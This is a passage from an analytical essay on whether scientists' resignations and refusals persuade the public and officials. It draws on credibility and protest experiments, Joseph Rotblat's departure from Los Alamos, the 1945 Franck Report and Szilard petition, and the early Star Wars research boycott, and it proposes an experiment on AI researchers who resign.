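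Attari and colleagues also report that 69 of the 81 participants who found the advocate of a carbon tax most credible supported the tax, compared with 4 of the 34 who found him least credible. People who already like carbon taxes may be readier to trust someone who recommends one, so these figures may overstate the effect of credibility. The difference of 0.2 points is more reliable because the researchers assigned the stories at random.

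Both versions of this story mentioned the researcher's energy use, so it is unclear whether the modest researcher gained support or the wasteful one lost it. If hypocrisy explains most of the difference, an AI researcher who warns of catastrophe while training the next model will be less persuasive, but a university professor who never worked at a lab may be as persuasive as a researcher who resigned from one.

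A separate survey of 1,772 participants had an encouraging result for people who have spent years building AI. Some participants read that the climate researcher used to fly all over the world but now flew only twice a year. His credibility was close to that of a researcher who had always had a small carbon footprint, even though he still flew. People seem to have judged him by his current behavior.

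Participants in the policy survey were better educated and more liberal than Americans in general, and they reported their views minutes after reading a story. Attari and colleagues did not know how long the effects would last or whether participants would act on their views. They also cite evidence that legislators respond much more to organised activists than to public opinion.

### What moves politicians

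*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested how politicians respond to demonstrations. In the spring of 2015, 269 Belgian members of parliament, ministers and party leaders agreed to take part, 65% of those approached. Each watched two invented television reports about a demonstration for fairer treatment of asylum seekers. The reports varied in how large the crowd was, how committed the demonstrators appeared, whether they were peaceful, and whether they agreed on what they wanted. The politicians then rated, from 0 to 10, how important the issue was, how far they agreed with the demonstrators, and how likely they were to act.

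Increasing the crowd from about 500 to more than 5,000 raised these ratings by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points, as did making a single clear demand instead of several. Peaceful behaviour raised agreement by about 0.4 but had no clear effect on the other two ratings. A demonstration with all the favourable features scored 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for one with none. These effects are small compared with the differences associated with politicians' existing opinions. The most sympathetic kind of politician would rate the issue's importance at about 9.4 and the least sympathetic at about 3.0.

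Commitment had no statistically significant effect, though all three estimates were slightly positive. Wouters and Walgrave were testing the effect of persistence, not sacrifice. In the report on a committed crowd, the demonstrators had marched ten days earlier and planned to march again the following week, but nobody had lost a job or gone to prison.

The size of the crowd is also hard to interpret, because the reports described the large crowd as much larger than expected and the small crowd as much smaller than expected. In Lohmann's model of protest, the leader responds to how far turnout exceeds the number of extremists he expected. The Belgian politicians may have responded similarly, or they may have responded only to the crowd's size.

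The politicians had reason to consider the number of demonstrators, since demonstrators and their sympathisers vote. A few hundred AI researchers are too few to threaten many politicians at an election, so a walkout would have to influence officials through the researchers' expertise or its effect on the wider public. The finding about clear demands may apply more readily to a walkout. The insiders who spoke to Madison Mills disagreed about whether the companies could fix the problem or should stop training, and a walkout divided in the same way would probably achieve less than one with a single demand.

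The effect of the number of participants may also depend on the audience. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests* describes an experiment in which 1,003 local politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests. Large protests mainly affected what the politicians would put on their own party's agenda.

### Warnings about AI

There doesn't seem to be an experiment in which people read the same warning about AI from a chief executive, a current employee, someone who resigned and an academic, let alone one that also varied how much the speaker gave up. Such an experiment may have appeared in a psychology or political science journal without attracting much notice.

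*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of 89 people before and after a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with no significant difference between academics and others. Since everyone attended the same event, the poll can't show whether a speaker who had made a personal sacrifice would have raised the estimates further. The audience was also unusually worried to begin with.

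### From solar panels to resignations

The evidence from solar panels and carbon footprints supports one part of the argument for refusal, that people judge what a speaker believes by what she does. They would probably judge an AI researcher the same way, so one who resigns over a danger should seem more sincere than one who describes the same danger and keeps building AI.

It is less clear that listeners would think a resigning researcher is right, as well as sincere. A solar organiser faces the same decision as his neighbours, whether to put panels on a roof, so his sincere belief that it is worthwhile is directly useful to them. They can also ask to see his electricity bills. Someone who watches another person eat a mushroom can wait to see if that person falls ill. Nobody can check a researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe like this. The lack of other evidence might lead people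 to rely more on her, or to decide that she is sincere but has frightened herself. We can't tell which from these experiments, because none of them involved a danger that listeners couldn't check.

A resignation also has more possible explanations than installing solar panels, since the researcher may be exhausted or have a better offer. Neighbours in Connecticut could talk to the organiser during the campaign, while most people learn of a resignation from a headline that may not mention what the researcher gave up. The researcher also wants the public to support regulation rather than do as she did, so the shift of 0.2 points in policy support is a better guide than the larger effects on people's plans for their own homes. It would be optimistic to expect a larger shift from reading about a single resignation.

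However, a resignation may reach people who would never have heard the warning otherwise, because journalists often find a resignation more newsworthy than another open letter. Experiments can miss this difference in reach, since participants read whatever the researchers give them. Even a small effect on each reader could matter a good deal if millions of people read about the resignation.

An experiment could separate the effect of the sacrifice from the effect of leaving. Every participant would read the same warning from a researcher with the same job and experience. In four versions of the story, she would:

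- stay at the lab and lose nothing;
- stay, but lose a $500,000 bonus for speaking out;
- resign just after $500,000 in shares had vested;
- resign just before they vested, and lose them.

If a sacrifice persuades people, they should believe the researcher more when she loses $500,000 than when she loses nothing, whether she stays or leaves. If people only want her conduct to match her warning, they should believe her more when she resigns than when she stays, regardless of what she loses by resigning. Other groups could read the warning from a chief executive or an academic, or read about a resignation without learning how much the person lost.

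Participants should answer separate questions about whether she is sincere, whether she is well placed to judge the danger, how likely a catastrophe is, and whether they would support an inspection or a halt to training. Asking them again a month later would show whether the effect lasts. If answers vary as much as they did in the carbon-footprint survey, about 300 people per version would usually be enough to detect a shift of 0.2 points in policy support. Detecting a shift half that size would take about 1,200 per version, or 4,800 across the four main versions.

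Some participants who read about a researcher's resignation should also read that the lab filled her post within a week. If that made her warning less credible to them, advocates of refusal would have to explain to the public why it shouldn't. Other participants should read that 999 of her colleagues stayed, which ought to make a careful reader less alarmed. The same stories could then go to legislators and their staff, who may be quicker than the public to ask how many people stayed and why.

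## Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos in 1944

At the end of 1944, Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. He is the only scientist known to have left it for moral reasons. He first explained his decision in print four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

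### A bomb to deter a bomb

In early 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormous explosion. That April he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. In August he went back to Warsaw to fetch his wife, Tola, and asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on an atomic bomb. Wertenstein said that he would not do it himself but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience, as Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*). Tola was too ill to travel, so Rotblat returned to Liverpool alone just before Germany invaded. Poland fell within weeks, and he asked Chadwick to start research on a bomb.

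In a passage of the essay that Miller quotes in *leaving manhatten project* (2005), Rotblat explains that he wanted the bomb only as a threat, to stop Germany from using one. He never meant anyone to drop it, "not even against the Germans". His reason for doing the work therefore depended on an assumption about Germany that might turn out to be false.

Early in 1944 Rotblat followed Chadwick, who now led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, to Los Alamos. The Americans had asked for British subjects only. He declined British citizenship because he planned to go home after the war, and Chadwick persuaded General Leslie Groves, the project's director, to make an exception for him.

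### Groves's remark and Chadwick's news

In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was staying. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the essay, that Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that the Americans were betraying an ally. He was also talking to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West.

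The size of the project made Rotblat doubt that Germany would build a bomb. If the Americans still hadn't finished after spending so much money and labour, a country losing a war was unlikely to finish first. He said in 1998 that he stayed because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut. Late in 1944 Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, Germany was not working on a bomb, and within days Rotblat asked to leave.

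Chadwick took the request to the head of security, Peer de Silva, who showed him a thick dossier on Rotblat. It described a plot in which Rotblat would return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. A small part of it was true, since Rotblat had been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. In an unpublished article quoted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*, he wrote that they had talked about literature, the war and his personal life, but never the bomb. The agents had given dates for the conversations they reported, and Rotblat could show that he had been elsewhere.

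De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. A writer in The New York Review of Books who had exchanged e-mails with Rotblat reports that security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. After a farewell party, he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

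### The dispute over his motive

Nearly all of this account comes from Rotblat himself, long after the event, and some archives are cautious about it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's short profile says he left "ostensibly on grounds of conscience", though its introduction to his interview omits "ostensibly". The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* accepts that he left for moral reasons but cites only Rotblat for Groves's remark.

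According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argued in a talk that Rotblat's own side had pushed him out. Groves had reluctantly allowed several French scientists to join the project in Canada. They wanted to return to liberated Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known communist, which caused a row between the Americans and the British. Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

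The French dispute can't have been Rotblat's reason for leaving, although it may have made Chadwick more willing to let him go. Wellerstein places the dispute in December 1944. Rotblat told Sherwin that Chadwick had brought the news about Germany in October, while the Department of Energy puts it in November. On either date, Rotblat asked to leave before the dispute began.

Sherwin doubted the October date because the best evidence came later from Alsos, the American mission that followed the armies into Europe to investigate German bomb research. The historian Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, says Groves was not convinced until the end of November or early December. If Chadwick got the news from Groves, Rotblat would have made his request around the time of the French row, and the two explanations would be hard to separate. Rotblat stood by the October date, saying Chadwick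 often saw intelligence before others and had once asked him to calculate whether the Germans could poison London with radioactive shells.

Rotblat also remembered Chadwick objecting to his departure because it would cause trouble with the Americans, which suggests that Chadwick wasn't trying to get rid of him. But *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) quotes a letter in which Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool.

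Norris also asks why Rotblat stayed for another eight months if Groves's remark was such a shock. The delay is hard to explain in popular versions of the story in which he left because of the remark. It is consistent with Rotblat's own account, since he told The New York Review of Books that he decided to leave because of the news about Germany.

Rotblat's memory was not perfect. His wording of Groves's remark varied slightly: subduing the Russians was the bomb's "real purpose" in the essay, only one of its purposes when he spoke to Sherwin, and its "whole purpose" in another interview. He also wrote that a box containing all his documents had vanished on a train as he left the country, yet many of his personal papers from Los Alamos are now in an archive in Cambridge. But the gist of the remark is believable, because Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from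 about two weeks after he took charge. Brown has suggested that Groves may have made the remark to test Rotblat's loyalty.

Rotblat also had personal reasons for leaving. He had heard nothing from his wife since December 1939, and he had always meant to go home. At the start of the essay, he warned that he was leaving out personal matters but did not consider them unimportant. Most likely, the German news ended his reason for staying, while his family and Chadwick's plans for Liverpool made it easier to go. Brown now calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the essay suggests, but "no less noble".

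### What anyone could have learned in 1944

If this reading is right, Rotblat was sincere, and he gave up work on some of the most advanced physics in the world. He went ahead even after he learned that security officers had accused him of spying. He kept his profession, since Liverpool put him in charge of its nuclear research. The accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964, but he could hardly have foreseen that when he asked to leave, so the exclusion isn't evidence of how strongly he felt.

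Rotblat's departure could not influence the public, which didn't know that the laboratory existed. His colleagues knew he had left, but they wrongly believed it was because his wife had disappeared in occupied Poland. A man with that reason would be about as likely to leave whether or not Germany was building a bomb, so his departure had a likelihood ratio close to 1 in the signalling model. Most of the few people who knew his real reason already had the intelligence about the German bomb project, so they had little to learn from his leaving.

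Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined the project because they feared a German bomb. Norris says that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news from Alsos to keep them working. If Rotblat had been free to explain why he was leaving, the other scientists could have learned that their main reason for being there had gone.

Had Rotblat made his reasons for leaving public, most of his colleagues would probably have stayed. The work continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Rotblat asked colleagues, mostly years later, why they had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity, because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others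 decide how to use it. An observer who assumed that everyone who stayed had judged the project to be justified would have been wrong about many of them.

A colleague's example might still have persuaded a few who were undecided, even though news of Germany's surrender had not, but Rotblat never had the chance to try. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

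The secrecy also makes it hard to know how unusual he was. If he had not written his essay, historians might still believe that he left because of his wife. Other scientists may have left for similar reasons and given equally respectable excuses, so it is safer to call him the only one we know of. Refusing to join could be even less visible, because there was no departure for anyone to ask about. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names Max Born and Lise Meitner as leading physicists who would have nothing to do with the project.

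### Forty years of silence

De Silva's order explains why Rotblat kept silent during the war, but not why he stayed silent for the next forty years. Rotblat told Sherwin that he had felt free to talk once he was back in Britain, but for a long time he didn't want to. He wrote the essay only because John Holdren, a member of the *Bulletin*'s board, required it in return for a favour. The editor of the antinuclear magazine *Nuclear Times* recalls in *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle* that he had never heard of Rotblat when the essay appeared. Sherwin, who had written a book about the bomb, was embarrassed by how much of the story he had missed.

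Rotblat's story would probably have had the most effect in August 1945, when people were first asking what the bomb meant and whether its makers approved of it. Instead they heard from scientists who had stayed, including the group in Chicago that had argued in June against using the bomb on Japanese cities without warning.

### Campaigning, Pugwash and the Nobel Prize

Rotblat became a campaigner because of Hiroshima. Brown writes that the bombings deepened Rotblat's despair at learning that his wife was dead, and that he then resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to move from nuclear physics into medicine. The move to medicine took some time. According to Wellerstein, Brown noted that for several years after the war Rotblat kept teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme.

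Rotblat took up the chair of physics at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London in 1950. Chadwick had tried to stop him by saying that he was close to election to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, but would never be elected if he went. The Society elected him at 86. This second refusal was less famous than his departure from Los Alamos but in one respect a clearer signal, because other physicists could see it and he had been warned that it would end his chances of election.

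Rotblat's public work began with the Atomic Scientists Association, which he helped to found in 1946, and a travelling exhibition on nuclear energy called the Atom Train. The association lost its influence after Britain decided to make its own bomb, because senior members close to the government blocked antinuclear statements. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. Rotblat worked out from an analysis of the dust that the bomb must have had three stages and produced far more fallout than the Americans had admitted. Brown points out that he used no inside knowledge.

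Rotblat shared these findings with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who organised a manifesto against nuclear war with Albert Einstein's support. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) explains that Russell asked him to chair the press conference in July 1955 because Russell feared technical questions about the hydrogen bomb, and Rotblat was the only one of the eleven signatories who had worked on the Manhattan Project. What Rotblat had learned at Los Alamos made him useful to Russell, and he would have been just as useful if he had stayed until the end.

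The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union, first met in 1957. The participants usually talked in private, spoke for themselves and not for their governments, and kept talking when official relations broke down. Rotblat ran the organisation as secretary-general until 1973 and took great care over its reputation. In 1960 he persuaded his colleagues to turn down an invitation to a disarmament congress in Moscow because it was plainly a propaganda exercise. The Soviet scientist who delivered the invitation later thanked him privately.

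Times Higher Education's review of Brown's biography, *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), credits Rotblat with influencing governments on disarmament but adds that Pugwash was sometimes poorly led. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the part that nuclear arms played in international politics. By then the essay had been in print for ten years, and the story of his departure may well have added to his moral authority. But the prize citation does not mention his departure, and he did his main work with Pugwash before most people could have known about it.

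Eugene Rabinowitch, by comparison, was still working in the Chicago branch of the Manhattan Project in the summer of 1945. He then edited the *Bulletin* from its founding until his death in 1973, wrote more than a hundred leading articles urging scientists to take responsibility for their discoveries, and worked out the agenda for the first Pugwash conference with Rotblat.

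## The Franck Report of 1945

Rabinowitch began campaigning in June 1945, when he drafted a secret report in which seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago urged the government not to drop an atomic bomb on Japan without warning. None of them resigned in protest or told the public. In Hirschman's terms the report was voice, but only a handful of officials could read it.

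### What the seven scientists argued

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, briefed the laboratory's staff the next day, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*. Within days James Franck, a German-born physicist and Nobel laureate, was leading a committee on the bomb's political consequences. Its best-known members besides Rabinowitch were the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the physicist Leo Szilard, who had drafted Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about atomic power. The others were Donald Hughes, Joyce Stearns and a doctor, J. J. Nickson.

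In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) claimed no authority on national policy. They felt obliged to write because they were among the few citizens "cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind was unaware of.

The Franck Report first argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. Soviet scientists had understood the basic physics in 1940 and could catch up within a few years. The United States could not monopolize the world's uranium either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and would almost certainly find some. A larger stockpile would not bring safety, because a country that feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and America's crowded industrial cities were easy targets. Without an international agreement, the only protection would be to scatter the country's people and factories.

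The scientists thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

An agreement on nuclear weapons would need inspectors to ration uranium ore or account for every pound of it, and governments would have to trust each other enough to let them in. The scientists warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust. Other countries would hardly believe that a nation wanted to abolish a weapon it had secretly built and suddenly used. The scientists also doubted that the first bombs would make Japan surrender, since ordinary bombing was already burning down its main cities. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan then rejected an ultimatum, America might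 still use the bomb if the United Nations and the American public approved.

The Franck Report also argued that if international control was hopeless, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because the arms race would begin as soon as other countries knew that the bomb worked. Keeping quiet would lengthen America's lead. The scientists allowed an exception if the public would not pay for further research without seeing results. The report therefore gave both optimists and pessimists about the Soviet Union a reason to reject a surprise attack.

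Much of this was political prediction, and the scientists had no special knowledge of how Stalin or the Japanese cabinet would react. The officials who received the report also knew much of it already. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) includes a September 1944 memorandum in which two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, told Stimson that secrecy had limits and that an arms race might follow without international inspection. The public knew none of this, and it was a crime to tell them. Each of the report's six copies carried a warning about the Espionage Act.

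### What happened to the report

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton added a covering note complaining that the scientists had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He thought they had also overlooked that the world would have no adequate warning of the next war if nobody used the bomb in this one. He nevertheless urged Stimson to study the report.

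It is uncertain whether Stimson read the report. The museum doubts that he ever saw it, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power* (2016), he responded to it by asking the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel for its opinion. On 26 June his assistant George Harrison sent him a summary of its main arguments. By the end of June, Stimson probably knew what the Chicago scientists wanted, even if he never read the sixteen-page report itself.

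The panel consisted of Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they wrote that they could propose no demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. But they wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it.

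Franck's committee judged a demonstration mainly by its effect on a future agreement, while the panel judged it by whether Japan would surrender. Both groups said they were not experts in politics, and the panel added that its members' colleagues were divided. An official could therefore have cited eminent physicists in support of either course. The Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation on 21 June.

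### The petition and the poll

By July Szilard no longer expected to stop the bombing, but he wanted scientists to go on record against it on moral grounds. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had announced detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Seventy people at Chicago, including Szilard, signed the final version of 17 July. Of the six others who had signed the Franck Report, only Nickson signed the petition.

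At the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, at least 67 scientists signed a different text asking for a demonstration. One of them, the microbiologist Howard Gest, later went through the files in the National Archives and counted about 150 signatures across all versions, a figure he gives in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. The petition did not circulate at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller that scientists had no business meddling in politics. In an interview quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Teller said he was ashamed of having listened. Oppenheimer had himself advised Stimson on the same question a month earlier.

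Szilard reluctantly agreed to use official channels and gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to General Groves, and it reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad. Harrison put it in a secret file, and Truman never saw it. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained in 1946 that the proper authorities had already settled the matter and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the panel.

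Szilard tried to publish his petition soon after the bombings, but Groves had it classified as secret. An officer explained to Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension inside the project that could have slowed the work. The army evidently thought the public would learn something from the signatures. The petition stayed secret until 1958.

Signing may also have carried some risk. The archives contain two later lists that sort the Chicago signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and often record when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. If the signatories foresaw this risk, their willingness to sign was some evidence that they meant what they signed.

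Compton also wanted to know what the rest of the laboratory thought, and asked the chemist Farrington Daniels to hold a secret poll. About two-thirds of the eligible staff voted. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these results:

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
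| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the poll to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the poll before the first bomb test on 16 July, which makes Thursday 12 July more likely.

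Nichols told Groves that the poll and petitions generally supported the existing plans. In his memoirs he added the first two rows of the poll and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third rows and found that 72% wanted a demonstration and a chance to surrender first. Both sums are correct, but they support different conclusions because each includes the 69 people who chose "a military demonstration in Japan", which doesn't specify whether the bomb would fall on anyone.

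The voters marked their ballots privately, so they were less likely than people signing a petition to copy one another. But the ambiguous wording and the secrecy let Nichols interpret the result as he liked. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the figures in 1948.

### Would a mass resignation have done more?

Six of the seven scientists stayed in their jobs after submitting their report, and Stearns left in July to become a university dean. Suppose Franck, Szilard and fifty colleagues had instead resigned together on 12 June.

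Resignations could hardly have delayed the bomb. According to the CERN Courier, Chicago had largely solved its main problems by then, while Los Alamos was still racing to finish. The public could have learned no more from the resignations than it had from Rotblat's departure the year before, and anyone who explained them to a journalist would have risked prosecution. Officials who knew about the resignations could have weighed the panel's advice against them.

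Ralph Bard objected from a much stronger position, as Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee. On 27 June he dissented in writing and asked that Japan get a preliminary warning. He left his post on 1 July, and preparations continued. Gest quotes an account in which Bard also argued his case to Truman in person, but Burr notes that Bard later denied the meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

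It is also doubtful that fifty people would have left with Franck. In Daniels's poll, only 19 voters, or 13%, wanted to withhold the bomb from military use altogether. Many of the others might have signed a request for a demonstration but would not have abandoned war work to get one.

On the other hand, the scientists had little influence to lose by leaving. Rabinowitch recalled feeling that they were surrounded by a "soundproof wall", and that writing to Washington or going there brought no reaction. An assistant could file a report away, but somebody would have had to explain to Stimson why fifty scientists had walked out of a secret laboratory in wartime. Because they would have risked their careers and being suspected of disloyalty, he could hardly have dismissed the walkout as routine grumbling. The army would also have had a reason either to negotiate with fifty aggrieved people who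 knew atomic secrets or to silence them.

A walkout might also have brought the case for a demonstration of the bomb to Truman. His adviser Clark Clifford wrote that nobody ever gave Truman a full-scale argument for one. But Truman told Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough after such a terrible war. A walkout would probably have won the scientists a better hearing without preventing the bombing.

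As with Rotblat's story, the best time to tell the public would have been just after Hiroshima. News that some of the bomb's makers had quit to oppose a surprise attack would have been stronger evidence of conviction than a report, and the public could perhaps have had it months sooner. But it might also have backfired, because people relieved that the war was over could have seen the scientists as deserters, and much of the scientists' influence in Washington that winter came from having built the bomb.

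### The campaign of 1945–46

On 1 September 1945, Samuel Allison, who had called the countdown at the first bomb test, spoke to reporters in Chicago on behalf of seventeen scientists. The Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Force* (1945) reported him as saying that they would not work on anything they could not publish freely, and that under stiff censorship they would study "the colours of butterflies". The group included Fermi, according to the encyclopedia entry *Allison, Samuel King*, even though Fermi had advised military use of the bomb in June.

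Allison threatened a collective refusal over secrecy rather than weapons. The scientists had little to lose from the threat unless they carried it out, but it was believable because they could now return to ordinary university research. They were also speaking to the public, which Franck had not done in June.

That autumn, scientists from several wartime laboratories campaigned against the May–Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role in managing atomic energy. They preferred Senator Brien McMahon's bill for a civilian commission. Members of a new group, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, started the *Bulletin*, and Rabinowitch and the physicist John Simpson wrote in *Life* magazine that scientists had a duty to warn the public. Three months after Hiroshima, a writer in the *University of Chicago Magazine* attacked the assumption that secrecy meant security and accused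 Congress of rushing.

Franck's committee argued in secret that cities were vulnerable. Szilard later made the same argument to a Senate committee, saying that scattering America's industry and population would take ten years and cost $20 billion a year, while the Soviet Union would need only two or three years. A newspaper reported his estimate under the headline *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*.

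In January 1946, as part of this campaign, Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the Franck Report. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the officer who passed on the request. He noted that most of the information was already public, and he believed the scientists wanted to show that they had recognised the problems before the bombs fell. The report's date therefore gave it much of its value, because outsiders could now compare the scientists' predictions with what had happened since. That comparison was one way to check whether the scientists had shown good judgement as well as sincerity.

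The army insisted on cuts before the *Bulletin* published the report in May 1946, and some of them had nothing to do with technical secrets. One removed the warning that a surprise attack might destroy the chance of an international agreement. A censor obliterated another sentence so thoroughly that Wellerstein could not decipher it until 2014. As far as he can tell, it expressed the scientists' fear that other nations would come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

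The Senate passed McMahon's bill within weeks of the report's publication, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. The act gave control to a civilian commission but kept strict secrecy rules, and the commission went on making bombs. The scientists' larger aim was international control, but the American plan for it failed at the United Nations because of Soviet opposition.

### How much historians credit to the report

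The historians whose views Burr collects do not credit the report with changing the decision to bomb Japan. Barton Bernstein holds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Stan Norris describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real choice. The scientists could more easily have influenced such a choice, but this isn't evidence that they did.

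Sherwin also points out that Franck's committee and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack to shock the Soviet Union. The scientists feared the shock would ruin the chance of an agreement. Stimson, who in May had called the bomb a "master card" in diplomacy, could have accepted their prediction and still seen it as a reason to use the bomb.

The report probably also played a small part in the Atomic Energy Act, since the public could not read it until most of the lobbying was over. The strongest case for its influence is its effect on the people who wrote it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History regards Franck's committee as essentially the basis of the *Bulletin*, and says the report's failure helped prompt Szilard's petition.

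## The pledge against Star Wars research, 1985–86, and its effect on Congress and the public

Forty years after Franck's committee wrote its secret report, thousands of American scientists publicly refused money for Star Wars research and told Congress and the newspapers why. The Pentagon had far more applicants than it could pay, so the boycott could do little to slow the work. Any effect it had must have come from what legislators and the public learned from it.

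### A shield against missiles

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research on a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), formally began in January 1984, and its critics called it Star Wars. Engineers hoped to attack Soviet missiles as they climbed and released their warheads, and to attack the warheads as they crossed space and fell towards their targets. The possible weapons included lasers, particle beams and small homing rockets, some of them based in space.

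Critics doubted that Star Wars could protect cities. In a talk reported by the Michigan Daily, the physicist Daniel Axelrod pointed out that a defence that stopped 90% of 10,000 warheads would let 1,000 through. He also thought the shield looked like an attempt to remove the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. If Soviet leaders thought so too, an imperfect shield could make war more likely.

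Congress's own scientific advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, published a study in September 1985. According to a summary in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986), the study found that no defence could save nearly everyone if the Soviet Union was determined to destroy American cities, but that technology available or nearly ready could protect some of America's land-based missiles. Much of the later argument between scientists and officials was confused because Reagan promised the public a defence of people, while his officials often argued for something more modest.

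### Why the Pentagon wanted university researchers

The SDI office set up a branch to fund basic research at universities and small companies. In the spring of 1985 the branch's director, James Ionson, began recruiting academics and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, Ionson had reportedly told university researchers in March that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" to the programme and influence Congress to give it more money. Paul Gray, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), accused the office of using universities as political instruments.

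Ionson told Becker, in *SDI director says Soviets have shield* (1985), that people had misquoted him and that he had only meant to show Congress some good ideas. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that, shortly before leaving the office, Ionson called it "absolute garbage" to suggest that his programme was partly meant to build support on campuses. But the office did cite applications as a sign of academic enthusiasm. In August 1985 his colleague Dwight Duston dismissed the boycott in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* (1985) and pointed to academics' "overwhelming response" to the latest call for proposals.

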